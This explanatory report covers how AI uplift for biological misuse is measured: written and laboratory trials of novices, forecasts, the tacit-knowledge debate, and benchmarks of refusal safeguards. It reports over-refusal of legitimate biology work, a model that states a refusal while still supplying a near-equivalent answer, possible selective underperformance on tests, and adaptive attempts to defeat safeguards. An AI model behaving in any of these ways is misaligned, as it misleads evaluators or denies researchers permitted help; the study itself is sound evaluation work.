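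Later trials tested people with more training. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training worked on a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. For the trial of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic recruited 33 such biologists and included a scenario of a biological catastrophe. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and the control group averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The graders still judged none of the plans fully viable.

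The ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.64 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.7, lower than the 1.97 for the older model. This does not show that the newer model helped less, because the tasks were different and the people presumably were too. To measure a change between models, Anthropic would need to give both to similar people, with the same task, the same graders and a control group from the same period.

The control group averaged 0.37 out of a maximum of 1, so relative uplift could not exceed 2.7-fold and a fivefold threshold could not be met. For tasks like these, a threshold based on the score itself makes more sense, such as the share of plans without a fatal error.

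Even then, someone has to decide which share is too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive common thresholds for AI companies from expected harm. It gives illustrative estimates for cyberattacks but concludes that the biological evidence is too limited for a numerical threshold. The fivefold figure is therefore better understood as Anthropic's judgment than as a measured boundary between safe and dangerous.

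### How the same model can get a different result

Small trials measure uplift imprecisely. Zhang and colleagues mention eight to ten participants as an example of how small earlier studies were. Suppose each group has ten people, the true average scores are 25% without AI and 50% with it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Each group's average then has a standard error of about 8 points. If the control group happens to score 17%, a result of 50% with AI looks like almost threefold uplift, but if it scores 33%, the same result looks like 1.5-fold uplift. The model is the same in both cases, and the difference comes only from chance variation in the control group's score.

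The scoring rubric can matter just as much. A plan may get nine of ten required elements right and still be useless because of the tenth. It would score 90% if each correct element earned a point, but zero if the score depended on whether the plan would work. Partial credit can therefore make people seem close to success when the element they got wrong is the hardest part.

An answer's style may also raise its rubric score. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, though they were slightly less clear. A grader could mistake length for completeness, or could guess from the style who had used AI, and then the grading would no longer be blind. Most of the study's question sets avoided this problem because their correct answers were fixed in advance.

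Effort can also differ between groups. Participants always know whether they have AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and people in the control group may give up early because they feel disadvantaged. Zhang and colleagues let participants stop after half an hour without progress. The people who answered the questions were paid $28 an hour with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat or to keep going through a boring search, as a committed attacker might.

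A company may also update the model during the study, so that early and late participants use different systems. The model may also detect that it is being tested, and twenty people pasting in the same fictional scenario would be a fairly strong clue. Researchers have prompted language models to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on ordinary ones, so it is at least possible for a model to underperform selectively. The study underestimates uplift if the model helps participants less than it would help a real user, and overestimates it if the model treats the request as only an exercise and answers more freely. Researchers can look for these effects by comparing the answers to pasted instructions with the answers to questions that participants wrote themselves.

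### What a sound report contains

McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for biological evaluations does not cover randomised trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, mostly adapted from medicine, psychology and other fields with more experience of them. Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register their plan, including a single main outcome. Otherwise they could measure accuracy, completeness, speed and confidence, then emphasise whichever shows the effect they expected.

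The guidelines recommend using graders who don't know which group each participant was in and play no other part in the study, and measuring how well the graders agree. The suggested minimum reliability is 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers should log how long people worked and how much they used the AI, and report results with and without adjusting for time. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group to which they were assigned, including people who were given the AI but never opened it. Removing them would undo the random assignment, since people who ignore the AI may differ from the rest.

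Every result should come with its size in the original units and a confidence interval, especially when a company reports "no significant uplift". That phrase could describe an interval from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise, which is reassuring, or one from a 10-point fall to a 40-point rise, which does not rule out a large uplift.

The guidelines set a stricter threshold for statistical significance, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and advise planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting such effects at that threshold, a study needs roughly 170 to 300 people in each group, which is several times the size of most uplift studies.

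The stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms, which makes sense for a claim that AI improves productivity. It is more questionable for a safety test, where missing a real danger may be worse. In a study with 55 people in each group, which is typical of uplift studies, a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations would produce a significant result about 55% of the time at the usual threshold and 24% at the stricter one. A developer that applied the stricter threshold mechanically would find "no significant uplift" more often, even though its model was no safer. The guidelines reduce this problem by recommending that researchers treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree and consider tests designed to show that an effect is small.

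Some of the guidelines will be hard to follow in full because researchers need to keep hazardous details secret. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better studies.

Their most immediately useful part may be a template for stating a result, which names the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. For Zhang and colleagues' written questions, the statement might read "Among ten novices answering difficult biology questions over two months, access to several models from 2025 raised accuracy substantially compared with internet search alone. Applying this to other people, newer models or laboratory work requires more evidence." A hurried reader might remember the same study as showing that "AI makes novices better than experts", which is a much broader claim.

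### A good plan is not a completed experiment

Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be lowering two barriers to biological weapons: specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their results are good evidence that novices can now get expert-level answers to many written questions, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because written tasks do not test physical skill. The researchers say that whether the results carry over to physical laboratories is an urgent open question.

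Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a question set, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A confident mistake in an experiment could use up weeks of work and scarce materials before the person notices it. Among Zhang and colleagues' participants who said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

A written trial can also underestimate AI. Participants hand in their plans without trying them, so they can't tell the model what went wrong and ask what to change. The plans in the Mythos Preview trial show how a written trial could either overestimate or underestimate AI. No plan from either group would have worked as written, even though the groups' average scores were 27 points apart. Whether the higher-scoring plans were closer to working depends on how hard their remaining mistakes would be to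 find and fix in the lab.

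## Controlled studies in the laboratory

In a laboratory study, participants carry out their plan with real cells and liquids and find out whether it works, so researchers don't have to guess whether a mistake in a written protocol would have ruined the experiment. These studies are slow to run, and until 2026 the few public ones were short or had at most ten participants.

### A pilot with ten people

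*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first controlled laboratory studies, which took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and split them at random into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, and the other also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Participants had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took about three days, and each person could try twice.

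On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished after the second attempts, but its description of the control group's attempts accounts for only two. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what people could do without that help.

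The pilot was useful mainly for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version in the final study no longer seemed to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Testing with a question set would probably not have revealed either fault.

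Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because AI can add little when most of the control group succeeds without it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, divided into segments so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. They also think that uplift studies should drop formal significance tests and focus on describing how people use the AI. That is sensible with ten participants, but a developer can't determine from a description alone how large the effect is or whether it arose by chance.

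### The trial of 153 novices

The largest attempt to measure the effect is the trial of 153 novices mentioned in earlier sections. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, about half of them studying biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

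The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial tested capability more than safeguards. Before the assignment, everyone had the same four hours of training in using language models.

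The study had five tasks: handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. The researchers called the middle three the core tasks because together they model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk stand-ins. The virus, for example, does not cause disease and cannot replicate on its own.

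Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them safety but no techniques. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials and didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only 156 hours, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for advice. The completion rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both worked under the same conditions.

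The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers had registered the main outcome publicly before the trial began.

### What the participants completed

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative uplift, or risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also gives results for the separate tasks:

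| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the AI group did almost 14 percentage points better. The P value was 0.059, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but that comparison excludes dropouts, which partly undoes the random assignment. A significant result was also easier to get because the researchers tested only whether AI helped, not whether it harmed, and did not correct for testing several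 tasks.

The AI group also did better on other measures of the same task. It succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. Together these results are fairly good evidence, though not proof, that AI helped novices grow cells.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of assembling DNA. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. A few more persistent people in one group could therefore put it ahead at almost every step. When the researchers modelled how far each person got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

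Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. Using the same statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks.

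Pooling makes these estimates more precise by assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are similar. The relatively strong evidence on growing cells therefore raises the estimates for the other tasks. If AI is good at explaining cell culture but bad at choosing DNA, the average may describe neither task well.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The interval for the main result runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so it includes both no effect and a doubling. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have turned its apparent disadvantage into an advantage.

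Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected from pilot work. They had assumed completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, which would have given a trial with about 75 people per group a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise to about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people per group.

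The nine successes are decent evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but only weak evidence against a doubling. If AI made no difference, about half of the successes should come from the AI group, and if it doubled the completion rate, about two-thirds should. Four of the nine did, which is roughly 2.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now give a doubling a probability of about 29%. The same calculation for a fivefold increase gives odds of about 33 to 1 against it.

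This also shows a drawback of the advice from Los Alamos. A task that almost nobody can complete without AI leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it produces so few successes that researchers can detect only a large improvement. Dividing the task into segments helps, because they can detect smaller effects in the early segments even if hardly anyone reaches the end.

### What forecasters expected

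Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| 30 generalists with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts of another 30 people, all biosecurity experts, fell between those of the generalists and the virologists.

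The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish with AI. They expected 27%, but even allowing for chance, the AI group's result is hard to reconcile with a true completion rate above about 13%. They also predicted that AI would raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points, while the upper end of the trial's interval for the difference was 6.9 points.

They were less clearly wrong about relative uplift. An increase from 12% to 27% is 2.25-fold, which is within the trial's wide interval. The virologists were furthest from the actual completion rates, but their medians imply a ratio of only 1.3, about the same as the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. Their main mistake was to overestimate what novices could do in eight weeks, with or without AI.

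Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and reconsidered the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Small changes make sense because the main result could rule out little and the trial left out much of what a real attack would involve.

The forecasters also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group finished and the internet group stayed at 5%, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants finished, it would be 1.3%. A tenfold rise in the success rate, from 5% to 50%, would thus raise their estimate only about fourfold, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain.

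### How small gains can multiply

A modest improvement on each task can become a large one over a whole project. Suppose someone has to complete three independent tasks and has a 40% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If an AI makes success at each task 1.4 times as likely, the chance rises to 56% for each task and 17.6% for all three. The uplift for the whole project is 1.4³, or about 2.7-fold.

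This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. At the other extreme, if the same 40% of people succeeded at everything and everyone else failed at everything, AI would raise the completion rate from 40% to 56%, only a 1.4-fold increase.

The tasks in the trial were far from independent. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks gives about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. One reason is that participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Another is probably that some people were good at laboratory work in general. The AI's effect may also have differed between tasks, so the 2.7-fold figure illustrates what could happen and is not an estimate from the trial.

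Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI uses the same kind of multiplication to argue for less concern. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she points out that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. She expects AI to help mainly with research and planning, so overall success would remain very unlikely.

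The conclusion depends on how many steps AI improves. If it raises two of the seven chances from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all seven steps rises from 0.8% to 1.5%. If it raises all seven, that chance reaches 8.2%, ten times the starting figure. Olvera's calculation also assumes a single try at each step. With three independent tries per step, the chance of completing all seven would be about 39% even without AI. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who has misunderstood the problem will probably fail again in the same way, and each attempt uses time and materials. Still, her example omits patience, which can matter as much as skill.

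### Why high test scores did not carry over

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, notes in an article for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People with access to o3 and several similar models still did little better in the laboratory than people without them.

Part of the explanation may be that experts write the test questions, while a novice at the bench has to work out what to ask. The study of written tasks by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, because novices using similar models improved a lot when the problems were already formulated for them.

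The participants may also have used the models badly. Their use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of text) over the eight weeks. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells or an unfamiliar machine would have been an obvious thing to upload. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could count only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models, not those sent to Claude.

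People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which is at most weak evidence against this explanation. People who are stuck probably ask more questions, and this would hide a benefit from heavy use. The amount of text is also a poor measure of the quality of the prompts. And the data are so uncertain that heavy use could have been anything from quite helpful to somewhat harmful.

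Righetti thinks the trial may therefore underestimate how much the same models could help once people have had months to practise, or once other companies have built better tools around them. This seems right, though it doesn't settle how much of the disappointing result was due to the models and how much to the users.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do the work taught them things that a written answer could not.

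### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The popularity of YouTube is consistent with tacit knowledge being a large part of the difficulty. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery. People learn it by repeatedly failing under the eye of an experienced colleague. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to pipette a small amount of liquid correctly. If this kind of skill is the main barrier, an AI that explains protocols well can offer only limited help for now.

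Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish muscle memory, expert judgment that could be written down but rarely is, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

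The trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic laboratory skills. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of the internet group learned to handle liquids accurately and 55% managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. These results are stronger evidence than the large numbers of biology graduates and competition students that Jia and colleagues cite, because many of those people had teachers, which Olvera says learners need.

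The results for producing a virus are less favourable to their argument. Of the 95 people across both groups who grew cells successfully, 23 went on to produce the virus. Some of the others may have run out of time, but producing the virus was clearly harder to learn unaided than growing cells.

The two sides disagree mainly about which skills a dangerous project would require. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. On Jia and colleagues' scale, it can be one of the slowest skills to learn. The trial can't show how much of this skill an attacker would need, because its virus was simpler to make than some others, such as influenza.

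### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Tacit knowledge also does not fully explain the poor results in assembling DNA. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list of DNA sequences and find a suitable way to join them. They could make these choices entirely on a computer, where one might expect a language model to help most.

The models often gave wrong answers. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

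In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a follow-up, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), for which researchers reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct DNA pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory.

The new analysis counted what each person had actually used in the last attempt:

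| AI group, assembling DNA | Original count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded at the hands-on step | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method, so about half of the participants had no chance of success before they started the lab work. The original count had made it look as if almost everyone had made the right choices and most had then failed at the bench. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore a smaller barrier in this task than it had seemed.

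The new success rate of 41% probably overestimates how well the others would have done with the right pieces. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the rest would have failed for another reason. The count also covers only the last attempt, and some people may have used the right pieces earlier.

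A participant may also make a wrong choice because they left out information that the model needed or ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than newer models do, so weak elicitation accounted for some of the bad advice.

These numbers also cover only the AI group. They show one reason its members failed, but explaining the lack of uplift would require the same count for the internet group. If just as many people in that group chose the wrong pieces, the models' mistakes would have kept the AI group from gaining an advantage without putting it at a disadvantage.

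Even perfect advice on assembling DNA would have had a limited effect on the main result, because only 14 of the 77 people with AI produced the virus. The researchers supplied the DNA for that task, so success at it did not depend on participants' own cloning. If all 14 had also assembled DNA successfully, the completion rate would have been 18% instead of 5.2%. That would have been a striking result, but it assumes that none of the 14 would have made mistakes of their own in the cloning. A rate above 18% would have required more people to produce the virus, perhaps by using the time they saved.

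SecureBio also created the Virology Capabilities Test, and the trial had cast doubt on how well that test predicts laboratory success. Mak co-wrote both the transcript analysis and the essay on tacit knowledge. Counting what people used is clearly better than counting what they ordered, and these connections don't make the new count wrong. But the connections are a reason to want an independent team to repeat the coding.

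### Better answers are not a new trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back participants in 2025, and they suggest that future studies could find greater uplift. This is plausible, since a model that picks the right DNA pieces removes an obstacle that stopped dozens of people.

Testing a new model on a problem from an earlier study shows only what advice it gives. A novice still has to describe the problem, recognise the good answer, follow it and do the physical work. In a real conversation, a different first answer would also lead to different questions, which the old transcripts can't show. If researchers choose problems because the old models failed at them, the comparison will favour the new models, which may fail at different problems. To measure the effect of better advice on what people achieve, researchers would need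 a control group.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study. METR's article proposes running such trials about every six months, because four new leading models came out during Active Site's study.

A repeat would need a new cloning problem because the published analysis includes the answer to the old one. It would probably also need more participants or easier intermediate goals. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected about 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. A trial with 150 people could not reliably distinguish either figure from the 6.6% who finished without AI. If the true rate with AI rose to about 17%, such a trial would have a 73% chance of detecting the difference.

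Repeating the trial would also leave out people who already have laboratory experience. Righetti thinks studies of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when a team is trying to make something new than when novices are following established methods.

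## Tests of safeguards and records of real use

The laboratory trial of 153 novices used models without safety classifiers, but most people use AI through products that have them. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many also run separate filters that can block a request before the model answers.

A capability score doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work. *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Irish Times article on biological safeguards, reports that most biology and chemistry requests to Anthropic's leading model, Fable, go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. A virology test run directly on Fable would therefore measure a model that rarely answers the public's virology questions.

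A refusal does not show whether the model has the underlying ability, as Claude Opus 4's results on pathogen questions made clear. It may not even show that the model withheld its help. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, the model stated a refusal in every run of one protein-design task. It still earned marks in some runs because it then described an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Counting only the stated refusals would have given the safeguard a perfect score.

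OpenAI had switched off its external filters for those tests, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately the public product refuses. In its published principles, SecureBio asks developers for two versions of a model: one without safety filters or safety training, to measure ability, and one as close as possible to the product they will release.

### How BioTIER scores refusals

SecureBio's refusal benchmark consists of 542 requests, which 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort them into three sets:

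| Set | Requests | Content | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Refuse, with rare exceptions for safety testing |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research knowledge with real potential for misuse | Refuse the public, answer verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to risky topics | Always answer |

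Each model receives each request ten times, each time as a single message. If a filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three other language models vote on whether the response contains the specific information the user asked for. An answer with warnings still counts as an answer, but generic information counts as a refusal.

A model gets one score for the share of the first two sets it refuses and another for the share of the third set it answers. Both scores are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusals.

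Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and June 2026 and repeated the test on four of them on 2 July. These are some of the results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Same, on 2 July | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | – | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
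| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | – | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

Three of the four repeated results changed by 12 to 28 percentage points within about seven weeks, although the models' names, the requests and the grading stayed the same. Developers can change a filter at any time without announcing a new model, so a safeguard result should include the test date as well as the model's name.

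The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives newer scores for 13 open-weight models. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, 64.6%, and answered 97.2% of the harmless requests. Its apparent improvement on GPT-oss 120B is uncertain because the Beam team used different graders and three runs instead of ten. The refusal rate also describes only the model as released, since anyone who downloads it can train their copy to refuse less.

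Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on the company's own safety test, which covers many kinds of harm. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a reader who saw only the general figure would expect a better result in biology. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers break down their results by biological risk category and report needless refusals alongside them. It also recommends a separate report for each major version of a product, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

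BioTIER's main score has a similar weakness, because it combines two sets of requests that differ greatly in severity. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous requests and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 62.6%. A model that refused all the dual-use requests but answered 149 of the most dangerous ones would get the same score, though it would be far worse. If a developer has decided that the public should be able to ask some of the dual-use questions, a lower score also partly reflects a disagreement with SecureBio about policy.

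The score doesn't measure the quality of the answers either. Marshall and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on access to information, since an answer that counts as a failure of the safeguard may be wrong or useless.

### The trade-off between refusal and usefulness

The models that refused the largest share of harmful requests also refused the largest share of harmless ones. Making any given filter stricter will catch more dangerous requests but also block more legitimate ones. A filter that distinguishes the two more accurately, however, can improve one score without making the other much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on harmful requests was 28 percentage points higher in July, while its score on harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the change to a new filter outside the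 model.

Training can also shift the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering permissible ones. In an early experiment, the Beam team gave the same safety training to models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger model refused about half as many permissible requests, and its success rate on harmful ones was only about 3% lower.

SecureBio argues that cautious models mostly make mistakes on questions close to the boundary, not on plainly harmless biology. The counts support this, but SecureBio understates the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 boundary questions and 10 of the 84 ordinary ones, on subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology. A researcher refused on one ordinary question in eight would have good reason to complain. The boundary questions also include topics that many people work on every day, such as epidemiology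 and vaccines.

### What over-refusal costs biologists

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks. It included 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that resembled real research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often, so a refusal on this test, if anything, suggested that the request was legitimate.

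The test was deliberately difficult. Its legitimate tasks were full of alarming vocabulary and its hazardous ones were written to avoid it, so the results don't show how often an average biologist gets a refusal. They do suggest that many safeguards respond more to a request's general subject than to its danger. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

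When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The improvement was small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few judgments were left to count.

Needless refusals do more damage to an agent than to a chatbot, because a refusal at any step can stop the whole task.

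Patrick Boyle, a co-author of the benchmark, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when he uses frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, gives a more specific example. They asked several models to review the literature on a method of preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, for 4 to 99 cents each. Quick, an expert on the method, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

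This was one question with one judge, and users annoyed by refusals are more likely to write about them than satisfied users are. But the conclusion, that researchers in areas the filters treat as risky need a backup model, suggests that the filters can harm safety as well as science. The developer can no longer monitor a biologist who moves to an open-weight model, or anyone else who follows the same advice.

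Estimates of over-refusal also depend heavily on the questions. GPT-5.5 answered at least 98% of BioTIER's harmless requests but refused 58% of those in RefusalBench, another set of biology prompts, whose scores appliedscientific publishes. The gap is even wider for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which refused 91% of the harmless prompts on RefusalBench and hardly any on BioTIER. Different questions alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two teams may have accessed the model through different services or counted failed responses differently.

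### What 300 refusals in a row can show

Suppose a safeguard refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only failure rates above about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

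If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting past it at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, a tester would need about 5,800 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials of the same request usually aren't. Sending 30 requests ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the safeguard treats each request the same way every time, the test gives only 30 independent results, so the upper limit is about 10%.

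Even the 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and a model's refusal rate can vary widely by subject. In BioTIER, Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the harmful requests overall, but it answered more than four-fifths of those in one theme, which accounted for almost half of the harmful requests it answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme. Marshall and colleagues withhold its name for safety reasons. An attacker interested in that subject would rarely have met a refusal, and a test that left the theme out would have made the safeguard look better than it was.

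BioTIER also uses only single messages in English and doesn't try to defeat the safeguards. Adversarial testing covers some of this gap, because people or software try to get past the safeguards and adapt when an attempt fails. As with other red teaming, a clean result means little without details of who the testers were and how much time they spent. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found the refusals relatively robust, though some weakened when the experts changed how they asked. Because they hadn't systematically tried to defeat the safeguards, they remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could.

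A fixed failure rate also doesn't account for adversaries who learn. If someone finds a method that works on many kinds of request and shares it, the failure rate for everyone who uses it may jump from 1% to nearly 100% overnight and stay there until the developer fixes the problem.

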